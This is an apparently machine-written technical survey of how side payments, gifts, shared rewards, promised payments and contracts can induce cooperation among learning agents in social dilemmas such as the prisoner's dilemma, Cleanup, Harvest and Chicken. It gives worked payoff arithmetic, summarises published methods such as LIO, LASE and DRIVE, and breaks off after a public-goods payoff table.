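# Contracts, side payments and mediators as cooperation devices for learning agents

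## Social dilemmas and ways of changing the game

Agents that each pursue their own reward often reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Economists have long proposed remedies for people, such as side payments, enforceable contracts and trusted third parties. Machine learning researchers now try the same remedies on software agents that learn from experience. These remedies change the game, meaning the actions open to the agents and the rewards that follow, but leave the agents' goals as they are.

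### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The rewards below are from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), with agent 1's reward first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

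If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Agent 1 gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, so defection is a dominant action, meaning the best choice whatever the other agent does. Agent 2 has the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation always lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

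Welfare is the sum of all the agents' rewards. It is −2 when both agents cooperate, −3 when only one does and −4 when neither does. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, such as the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If both are defecting and only agent 2 switches to cooperating, welfare rises from −4 to −3, but this is not a Pareto improvement because agent 2's reward drops from −2 to −3. A transfer, which takes reward from one agent and gives the same amount to another, could cover agent 2's loss from agent 1's gain.

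A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and an agent that deviates from it alone gets −3 instead of −2.

In a game with stages, a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose agent 1 could commit, before play, to pay agent 2 1.5 for cooperating. Agent 2 might threaten to defect anyway, and if agent 1 believes the threat, it has no reason to make the offer. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Yet if agent 1 did make the offer, agent 2 would do better to cooperate, since it would receive 1.5 and give up only 1. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that no agent gain by deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

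The prisoner's dilemma is one of a wider family of games called social dilemmas. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define these using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A game qualifies if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have at least one of two motives to defect: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The running example qualifies, with R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, and has both motives. Games with only one motive also qualify, and in those defection need not be dominant. This report uses the term somewhat more narrowly, for games where each agent does best by an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it.

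### What independent learners do

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever brought more. Independent learners each do this on their own and treat the other agents as part of the environment. For the running example a line of algebra gives the result. If agent 1 cooperates with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability *q*, agent 1's expected reward is

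2*q* − *p* − 2.

Agent 1 controls only *p*, and raising *p* lowers its reward at the same rate whatever *q* is. A learner that follows the slope of its own reward therefore moves *p* down to zero. The term 2*q* would make cooperation worthwhile, but agent 2 controls *q* and is moving it to zero for the same reason.

Theorists often reason about a broader class, the no-regret learners, whose long-run average reward is at least that of the best single action in hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret as the total reward of the best fixed action minus the agent's own total, divided by the number of rounds. In the running example, the best fixed action is always defection and each round of cooperation forgoes exactly 1. Regret therefore equals the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated, and that share must fall to zero if regret does.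 For exponential weights, a common algorithm that favours actions that have earned more reward, Hartline's general bound is about 0.05 after 10,000 rounds of this game, so the agent would cooperate in at most about 5% of them on average. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, treat defection by no-regret agents in the prisoner's dilemma as well known and start from it.

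Regret is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for retaliation that a defection might have provoked. If two agents cooperate in every round and each is ready to punish a defection, each earns −1 a round but still has a regret of 1.

The theory of repeated games shows that cooperative equilibria exist when the same agents keep meeting, but learning agents may not find them. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents play an endlessly repeated dilemma, each following the exact slope of its own long-run reward. The agents could react to the previous round, so they could have played tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move). Over 50 training runs, they tended to end in mutual defection, with a reward of about −2 a round. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy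 gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria as "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise only their own reward.

Cooperation is hard for independent learners, but several results suggest that they do not always defect. Most of these results concern Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action, usually takes the one with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

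- *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners with memory can learn to cooperate in self-play, where an agent trains against itself.
- Even Q-learners without memory can cooperate for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains how. When both agents defect they rarely test cooperation, so each one's estimate of its value stays near what mutual cooperation used to pay. Both then return to cooperation together, and neither learns what it costs to cooperate alone.
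- Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that such cooperation dissolves in the long run if the agents keep exploring. The wait can be enormous, because it grows faster than exponentially as the agents give more weight to future rewards.

The newest of these results comes from *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), which simulated a population of 2,500 selfish learners that all played the repeated dilemma against one another, with the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the running example. Each learner's strategy consisted of two numbers: its chance of cooperating after the other agent cooperated and its chance after the other defected. The difference between the two is the learner's reciprocity. An agent gains by cooperating more when the other agent's reciprocity exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, here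 one half, because enough of the benefit then comes back. When all agents learned at the same speed, the population converged on unconditional defection. When speeds varied widely, it converged on a generous tit-for-tat that still cooperates after about half of all defections, because the slow learners kept their high reciprocity long enough for the others to gain by cooperating.

Learners that explore enough are thus almost certain to defect in a single encounter. In repeated play they also often defect, but this depends on memory, partners and even learning speeds. Someone who deploys one agent among strangers controls few of these conditions, which is a reason to look for devices that do not depend on them.

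### Cleanup, Harvest and the public goods game

In a one-shot game, cooperating is a single choice. Most experiments with learning agents also use Markov games, which run for many steps. At each step, the agents' joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. (The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with one state.) Two Markov games from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) recur throughout this literature. In both, agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

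In Cleanup, apple growth depends on a body of water some distance from the orchard. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode begins just above that level, so somebody has to clean before anybody can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent does better by staying among the apples while others clean, but if all the agents stay there, none of them gets any reward.

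In Harvest, apples are there from the start, and they regrow faster where more apples remain nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there again. Each agent gains immediately by picking quickly, but the group does better over the episode if everyone holds back. This makes Harvest a commons problem, where individuals have to give something up so that a shared resource survives, unlike Cleanup, which is a public goods problem where individuals have to contribute to something everyone shares.

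Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or to free-ride and comparing the rewards each kind received. In Harvest, for instance, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. They then trained groups of five ordinary self-interested learners, which failed to reach a good collective outcome in both games.

The two names now each cover several versions of a game, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable. In the original versions, agents saw an image of their surroundings and could fine one another with a beam. Christoffersen and colleagues removed the beam, replaced the image with a short list of positions and counts, and trained groups of two, four and eight. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt both games in *SocialJax* to run on graphics processors, with training at least 50 times faster than in the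 previous standard suite. Results also depend on group size. With two agents, the Harvest grid of Christoffersen and colleagues had so much room that the agents hardly got in each other's way, and selfish training gave the highest welfare of all the methods they tested. Because that setting posed hardly any dilemma, a device's lack of benefit there is not evidence that it fails.

The public goods game is simpler. Each of *N* agents invests an amount between 0 and 1. The game multiplies the total by 1.2 and divides it equally, so agent *i*'s reward is

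(1.2/*N*) × (sum of all investments) − (own investment).

With four agents, each unit invested returns 0.3 to everybody. The investor loses a net 0.7, the other three gain 0.9 between them, and welfare rises by 0.2. Each agent gets 0.2 if all invest fully and 0 if none do, but a lone free rider among three full investors gets 0.9. The temptation to free-ride is large compared with the gain from cooperation, and it grows with the size of the group because an investor's own share of the return shrinks. The experiments with language models use a three-player version with a multiplier of 1.5, in which each player either contributes one unit or keeps it.

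### Changing the agents or changing the game

One way to resolve a social dilemma is to change the agents' objectives. The most drastic method gives every agent the group's welfare as its own reward. In the running example, each agent then gets −2, −3 or −4, depending on whether two, one or none of them cooperate, and cooperation becomes dominant. Milder methods keep the individual reward and add a term that depends on how the agents' rewards compare. Social value orientation, which Guo and colleagues include in their suite, penalizes an agent when the ratio of others' rewards to its own deviates from a set target.

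Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion. Their agents lose a fraction β of any lead over another agent and a multiple α of any shortfall. In the running example, an agent that defects on a cooperator leads by 3, so defecting is worth −3β instead of 0. Cooperating, which is worth −1, is therefore the better reply to a cooperator whenever β exceeds one third. Defection is still the better reply to a defector, because cooperating would bring −3 and a further penalty for being behind. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation becomes one too. In the experiments, dislike of being ahead raised cooperation in Cleanup. Dislike of being behind was more effective in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent punished the others for overharvesting.

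Such methods work only if somebody chooses to use them. An owner whose agent cooperates with another cooperator gets −1, but could get 0 by switching to a selfish agent. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of self-driving cars, where a designer can program the rewards of the vehicles but not those of the people who use them. They also note that selfish agents can exploit agents that give up their own goals for the social good. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, apply the argument to language models, which in their tests consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. A model can be prompted or fine-tuned to be kinder, but only if its user or provider chooses to do so.

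Changing the game does not require that goodwill. If the new rules make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent, an owner has nothing to gain by installing a more selfish one. Ivanov and colleagues concede that the line between the two approaches can blur, since one can always describe a built-in concern for others as a payment from a third party. But someone has to fund a real payment, so it matters how small it can be while still inducing cooperation.

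New rules need an enforcer, meaning whatever carries out the agreed transfers or actions. In the experiments, the simulator does this automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents cannot break a contract, because the contract directly rewrites the rewards that the agents maximise. Outside a simulator, somebody has to observe what the agents did and make the payer pay, which takes resources. Kolumbus and colleagues observe that interactions between algorithms on online platforms still lack effective enforcement tools. Changing the game replaces trust in every agent and every owner with trust in one enforcer, so it helps only where a competent enforcer exists.

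### From Coase's bargain to four devices

The idea that the parties to a harm can bargain their way out of it goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), which imagines a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farm. A third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have it removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3, so the law determines who pays whom without changing the size of the herd.

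The same reasoning fits the running example. Defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. The other agent would pay up to 2 to prevent it, and the defector would accept anything above 1, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. Coase's argument requires that bargaining be free of cost and that the parties know at the outset who has which rights, since without that there is nothing to trade. Learning agents already meet the second condition, because each is free to defect and owes nothing for it. They have difficulty making a bargain hold, and the devices differ in how tightly they bind the agents.

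A gift is a transfer that an agent makes during play without prior obligation. A promised payment is a transfer that one agent commits to before play, without needing the others' consent, and that depends on the actions taken during play. A formal contract is a rule for transfers that binds the parties only if all of them accept it, and each party still chooses its own actions. A mediator chooses actions on behalf of the agents that have consented to it, and only those agents.

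## Gifts and shared rewards

The gift is the weakest device. It adds a single action to the game, which lets an agent give some of its reward to another. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer doesn't prescribe when to give, so the agents have to learn whether giving benefits them.

### Why gifts leave one-shot games unchanged

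In the running example, both agents would gain if agent 2 cooperated and agent 1 gave it 1.5 in return. But if agent 1 can give only after both have acted, the gift can't influence agent 2's choice. If both cooperated, giving 1.5 would only lower agent 1's reward from −1 to −2.5, so a self-interested agent 1 gives nothing, and if agent 2 foresees this, it defects.

Choosing the gift at the same moment as the action does not help either, as Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove. They study zero-sum gifts, where the giver loses exactly what the others gain. With *N* agents, agent *i* receives

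(reward from the game) − (own gift) + (sum of the others' gifts)/(*N* − 1).

Only the middle term depends on agent *i*'s gift, so adding a gift to any action lowers the agent's payoff, whatever the others do. Rational agents therefore give nothing, and the pure-strategy equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) are the same as in the original game. In the running example, both agents still defect.

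The proof covers only one-shot games. If the same agents meet repeatedly, one can cooperate only while the other keeps giving, which can make giving worthwhile. Wang and colleagues note that new equilibria of this kind may appear, but they focus on how gifts affect agents while they are still learning.

### Gifts during learning

When a game has several equilibria, gifts can affect which of them the learners reach. Wang and colleagues use Stag Hunt, in which two agents each choose to hunt or to forage. A forager always gets 1. Two hunters get 2 each, but a lone hunter gets a penalty *r* of −2, −6 or −10. Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both equilibria. Hunting is better only if the other agent hunts with probability above (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), which is 75%, 87.5% or about 92% for the three penalties. Learners that start out hunting about half the time therefore tend to end up foraging.

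Wang and colleagues modelled two learners that each follow the exact slope of their own expected reward. Each learner can hunt or forage, with or without giving a gift. The researchers calculated which equilibrium the pair reached from each point in a grid of starting policies. Gifts enlarged the basin of attraction of mutual hunting (the set of starting policies that lead to it) at all three penalties, and larger gifts enlarged it more.

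They explain this as a kind of insurance, in which a gift reduces the recipient's risk from hunting alone, but their equations suggest a different mechanism. A gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so it raises the value of hunting and foraging equally and doesn't change the recipient's gradient. It affects learning only through the reward the giver gives up. As an agent learns to stop giving, that lost reward pushes it disproportionately towards whichever plain action it already favours. An agent that hunts 60% of the time is well below the threshold and would usually slide into foraging without gifts, but this push can take it above the threshold.

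The experiments used deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners built on neural networks. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 randomly started runs that ended in mutual hunting, with gifts of 10.

| Version of Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Penalty −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Penalty −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Penalty −6, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
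| Penalty −6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Penalty −6, ten repeated rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when the penalty for hunting alone was highest. At the lowest penalty they were slightly harmful, perhaps because the additional actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, roughly four runs in five failed. Stag Hunt is also a favourable case because, unlike the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it has a good equilibrium for learners to find.

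Lupu and Precup had tested gifts a year earlier in a Markov game, a version of Harvest with ten agents. Each agent could fire a beam that split a gift of 1 among the agents it reached, or another beam that removed an agent from play for 25 steps. They compared three ways of funding the gifts:

- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses what it gives.
- With a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with 40 units that it can only give away.
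- With a replenishable budget, an agent earns one such unit for every two apples it collects.

Only the zero-sum rule moves existing reward from one agent to another. The budgets add new reward to the game.

All groups did about equally well for the first 1,000 episodes of training. The agents then became better at gathering and stripped the orchard. Returns collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, both without gifts and under the two budget rules. Under the zero-sum rule, returns dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

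Gifts shortened a bad phase of training, but the result does not show that agents used them to reward restraint. All the groups ended up with the same number of active agents, because they learned to protect the orchard by shooting one another out of the game. The zero-sum groups learned to do so sooner. The agents also couldn't tell each other apart or observe each other's actions directly, so it would have been hard to reward a particular agent for holding back. Later work uses the gifting action mostly as a baseline, which formal contracts outperform.

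### Learning what to give

An ordinary learner has trouble discovering that giving gifts can increase its own reward. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, while the recipient's behaviour changes only after many learning updates, usually spread over many episodes. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so the giver doesn't learn to connect the gift with its later benefit. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, an agent designed to overcome this problem.

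LIO has two parts that learn separately. Its policy chooses ordinary actions. Its incentive function, a neural network, takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions and returns a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed cap. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each adds the incentives it receives to its reward from the game.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that total.
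3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it gave in the first.

For the last step, the giver has to differentiate through the recipient's learning. By the chain rule, the effect of an incentive is the product of two factors: how much a slightly larger incentive would have changed the recipient's policy update, and how much that change in policy affects the giver's reward. The giver adds up these products over all recipients.

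Yang and colleagues use the same payoffs as the running example. If agent 1 gives *a* when agent 2 cooperates and *b* when it defects, cooperating is worth *a* − *b* − 1 more to agent 2 than defecting. Agent 2's probability of cooperating rises or falls in proportion to this amount. Agent 1 earns 2 more when agent 2 cooperates than when it defects, so agent 1's gradient always raises *a* and lowers *b*. Once *a* − *b* exceeds 1, agent 2 learns to cooperate. Agent 2 shapes agent 1 in the same way, and Yang and colleagues prove that the pair converges to mutual cooperation.

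The giver loses no reward in this proof or in the experiment on the same game. The Cleanup experiments did penalize giving, but only when training the incentive function, and with a coefficient of 0.0001. A gift of 1 therefore counted as a loss of 0.0001, and the reward from which the giver's policy learned did not fall at all. So LIO does not really deduct incentives from the giver's reward. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that this partly changes the nature of the original game.

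Yang and colleagues defend the separation by arguing that the policy does not choose the incentives and so should not learn from their cost. They also found that a large charge drives incentives to zero before either side can learn their effects. Both are good reasons for training the agent this way, but a real payer would still have to fund the incentives. The separation also biases the comparison against ordinary learners with a giving action, because those learners paid for their gifts in full.

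With that caveat, the results in Cleanup were strong. On both a 7×7 and a 10×10 map, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward came close to that of agents trained centrally to maximise the joint reward. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. During much of training, the harvester's incentive function gave a larger reward for successful cleaning than for a shot that missed the waste. It later rewarded misses too, probably because its partner no longer missed, so training no longer included misses to learn from. The harvester might well have collected enough apples to cover the rewards it gave, but the experiment did not require it to.

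LIO also depends on knowing how the other agent learns. The basic version uses the recipient's policy parameters and gradients, which a competitor would be unlikely to disclose. A decentralised version estimates the recipient's policy from its past actions and simulates the next update. Yang and colleagues tested it in Escape Room, where an agent must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. It solved the game with two and with three agents, though more slowly than the basic version. Even this version needs the recipient's observations and rewards, and assumes that the recipient is a reinforcement learner.

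That knowledge gives the giver power over a simpler agent. When Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, LIO paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself, for a joint reward near −3. If LIO had really paid the minimum incentive of about 1, it would have ended with −1 and its partner with −2. Mutual defection gives each agent −2, so LIO would have kept the whole gain.

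Kong and colleagues returned to gifts that come out of the giver's own reward. Their agent, LASE, gives each of the others a fraction of its reward based on how much that agent has just helped it. It takes the value of what the other agent did, subtracts the average value of what it predicted that agent might do, and divides the difference by the gap in value between that agent's most and least helpful actions. If the result is negative, it gives nothing. In larger groups it also divides by the number of other agents. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma where only immediate rewards count, a defector gets nothing and a cooperator gets a share equal to one minus the predicted probability that it would cooperate. The incentive these gifts provide therefore shrinks towards zero as cooperation becomes more predictable.

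Two LASE agents settled on cooperating about 93% of the time in a repeated dilemma with rewards of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for exploiting and −0.2 for being exploited. In a four-agent game of Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, and the other three gave it more than they gave each other. Rewards were more equal than among agents trained on the group's total reward, with an equality index (one minus the Gini coefficient) of about 0.80 against 0.50. The group-trained agents earned more overall, however. When Kong and colleagues put LASE among scripted agents, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples.

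However, LASE's rule for giving is built in rather than learned by maximising the agent's own reward, and in a single encounter the agent's owner would gain by switching the gifts off. So LASE partly changes the agents as well as the game, and it works only if owners are willing to deploy it.

### When the scale of rewards changes

An incentive must outweigh the temptation to defect, and a size that works at one scale of rewards can fail at another. LIO's designers set the maximum incentive by hand for each game, at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Cleanup. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study what happens when rewards drift during training, as they might with changing demand or a worn sensor.

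The problem is easiest to see in an earlier method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which agents exchange tokens that are each worth a fixed reward *x*. According to Altmann and colleagues, each agent gains 2*x* when both cooperate, and a defector that exploits a cooperator gives it *x*. In the running example, cooperating with a defector is worthwhile if −3 + *x* is at least −2, so the token must be worth at least 1. A token worth one third is enough to make cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile. If all the rewards grow tenfold, the token must be worth 10 for an agent to cooperate with a defector, and an agent still using tokens of 1 will defect. Like Lupu and Precup's budgets, MATE also creates reward. With tokens of 1, two cooperators each get 1 instead of the game's original −1.

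Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), which calculates incentives from the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

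Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting while agent 2 cooperates, so that agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 averages −3. Agent 1 reports 0, agent 2 replies with −3, and the adjustment swaps their rewards. When both agents choose the same action, the difference is zero and their rewards don't change. Cooperation becomes dominant because defecting on a cooperator now brings −3 and cooperating with a defector brings 0. If all rewards grow tenfold, the differences do too, so the adjustment doesn't need retuning.

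The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a twelve-agent Harvest and a game in which agents collect coins, where taking a coin of another agent's colour costs that agent 2. Altmann and colleagues ran every method 20 times and changed the rewards in four ways:

- With constant rewards, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in the coin games and in Harvest.
- When the rewards changed, MATE's cooperation deteriorated in every case but one (Harvest with steadily growing rewards), and it sometimes did worse than learners with no incentives at all.
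- LIO held up in the four-agent coin game but lost much of its cooperation elsewhere.
- DRIVE was hardly affected by three of the four patterns. Under the fourth, in which rewards oscillated and at times came close to zero, its cooperation dipped and then recovered.

DRIVE's robustness depends on agents following the protocol. If a defector in a two-agent game doesn't report its reward, it keeps the full 0 and the cooperator it exploits stays at −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding reports is not a stable advantage, because the agent also forgoes the benefits of the exchange, but in this encounter the defector still does better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. An agent can also gain by lying. A neighbour subtracts its own reply from its reward, so it benefits from overstating how badly off it is. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Someone would have to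 enforce the protocol before strangers could rely on it.

DRIVE also assumes that the agents' rewards are comparable, since the proof that it withstands rescaling assumes that everyone's rewards change in the same way. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how comparisons go wrong when rewards are not comparable. They take the payoffs of the running example and subtract 5 from everything agent 2 gets, as if it had a previous conviction. Defection is still dominant for both agents. But when agent 2 defects on a cooperating agent 1, agent 2 gets −5 and agent 1 gets −3, so the defector looks like the victim. Demir and colleagues did not test DRIVE, but the same arithmetic applies. Agent 2 would report −5, agent 1 would reply with +2, and the exploited agent would hand 2 to the defector. For inequity aversion and social value orientation, Demir and colleagues propose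 measuring each agent's reward against its own highest and lowest so far before comparing agents.

### Committing to a fixed share

A self-interested agent has no reason to give after a one-shot game, but it may have reason to bind itself beforehand. The simplest commitment is to hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns. In the running example, suppose both agents commit to handing over a share *s*. Agent 1 then ends up with (1 − *s*) of its own reward plus *s* of agent 2's. Switching from defection to cooperation lowers its own reward by 1 and raises agent 2's by 2, so its final reward changes by

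−(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 3*s* − 1.

This is zero at *s* = 1/3 and positive above it, whatever agent 2 does. Cooperation is therefore as good as defection at *s* = 1/3 and strictly better above it. With *s* = 0.4, the payoffs after sharing are as follows.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1.2, −1.8 | −2, −2 |

When both cooperate, the two transfers cancel out and each agent still gets −1, so the commitment changes what both agents do without lowering their rewards. Both agents have to commit, however. If only agent 1 committed to *s* = 0.4, both would still defect, and agent 2 would get −2.8 because it would take on part of agent 1's loss.

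Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) turn this calculation into a general method. They ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant for all. If defecting gains an agent *d* and cooperating brings the others *c* in total, and each of *n* agents divides what it gives up equally among the rest, the largest share it can keep is

*c*/(*c* + *d*(*n* − 1)).

For the running example, *c* = 2, *d* = 1 and *n* = 2, so each agent can keep two thirds of its rewards, which matches the third handed over. Agents in larger groups must give away much more. With the same *c* and *d*, ten agents could each keep only 2/11 of their rewards, or about 18%. In the four-agent public goods game, investing a unit leaves the investor 0.7 worse off and brings the others 0.9 in total, so each agent could keep 30%, only slightly more than the 25% it would keep if all four pooled everything.

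Equal division wastes reward if an agent's actions affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues therefore also consider a transfer matrix, a table that sets the share of its reward each agent gives to every other agent. They look for the matrix that maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps. Each agent's shares must add up to one, and no agent may gain by defecting, whatever the others do. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the matrix.

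Agents can keep much more of their rewards when they choose shares according to whose cooperation benefits whom. Suppose agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Each agent then needs to share only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, and it can keep *c*/(*c* + *d*) of its reward however large the ring is. For three agents with *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, that is 75%, compared with 60% under equal division. If every agent affects all the others equally, unequal shares do not let agents keep more than equal division does.

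The program has to check every combination of actions, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional agent. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved a 17-agent game in 86 seconds, but each further agent roughly tripled the time. The method also needs a complete table of payoffs, which nobody has for a Markov game such as Harvest. The agents may not agree to the recommended shares, either. In games where an agent gains from defecting only against a cooperator, an agent that expects the others to cooperate anyway would rather not sign. The method also assumes that all agents value the shared reward equally and that something enforces the agreement once they have received their rewards.

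## Payments promised before play

An agent that commits to a fixed share hands over the same fraction of its reward whatever the other agent does. An agent that promises a payment can instead decide in advance which outcomes trigger it. For example, a large donor to a charity may pledge to match other people's gifts, and a house buyer may put money in escrow, where a neutral party holds it and releases it once the seller has met the terms of the sale.

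Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, whose journal version appeared in 2005, set out the standard model, which has two stages. In the first, all agents announce at the same time how much they will pay each of the others for each possible outcome of the game. Payments can't be negative, and nobody can withdraw one later. In the second stage, the agents see all the promises and choose their actions. If the outcome is *x*, agent *i* ends up with

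(reward for *x*) + (payments promised to *i* for *x*) − (payments *i* promised for *x*).

A promise may depend on the payer's own action as well as the recipient's. Jackson and Wilkie assume that an outsider such as a court can observe the actions and collect the money, but they do not model this enforcement.

### Paying each other to cooperate

Suppose that in the running example each agent promises the other 1.1 for cooperating. The second stage then has these payoffs.

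| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.9, −1.1 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1.1, −1.9 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant, because an agent that cooperates gets −1 instead of −1.1 against a cooperator and −1.9 instead of −2 against a defector. If both cooperate, the two payments cancel and each agent keeps its −1. Independent learners with these payoffs would learn to cooperate for the same reason they learn to defect in the original game.

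The agents also have to choose their promises, and 1.1 is more than they need to offer. If agent 1 lowers its promise to 1.05, agent 2 still cooperates and agent 1 keeps an extra 0.05. An agent can gain in the same way by lowering any promise above 1, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium each agent promises exactly 1. Each agent then gets the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects, and the equilibrium depends on both cooperating anyway. If payments must be in whole units, promising one unit more than the minimum can also be an equilibrium, provided that each agent expects an indifferent partner to defect.

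In the notation for social dilemmas, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation becomes the better reply to a cooperator when the promised payment exceeds T − R, and to a defector when it exceeds P − S. Both differences are 1 in the running example, but they can differ widely in other games, and the success of promised payments depends on which is larger.

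### Promises that bind the payer

Agents that can promise anything won't necessarily promise to reward cooperation. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this danger with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight.

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
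| Agent 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, when agent 1 swerves and agent 2 goes straight. This is already a Nash equilibrium, but agent 1 gets only 1 from it and would get 2 if the roles were reversed. Suppose agent 1 promises to pay agent 2 20 if agent 1 swerves and agent 2 goes straight, which changes their payoffs for that outcome to −19 and 22. Going straight is now dominant for agent 1, since it brings 2 instead of 0 if agent 2 swerves and −10 instead of −19 if agent 2 goes straight. Agent 2's best response is to swerve, so agent 1 gets 2 and never has to pay the 20, but welfare falls from 3 to 2.

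The promise penalises agent 1 for swerving, which leaves agent 2 worse off even though the payment would go to agent 2. Any amount above 11 would have the same effect. Agent 2 can do the same by promising to pay 20 to agent 1 if agent 1 goes straight and agent 2 swerves. If both make their promises at once, going straight is dominant for both, so they crash and get −10 each.

Jackson and Wilkie found the same problem in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3.

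| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Agent 1 does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

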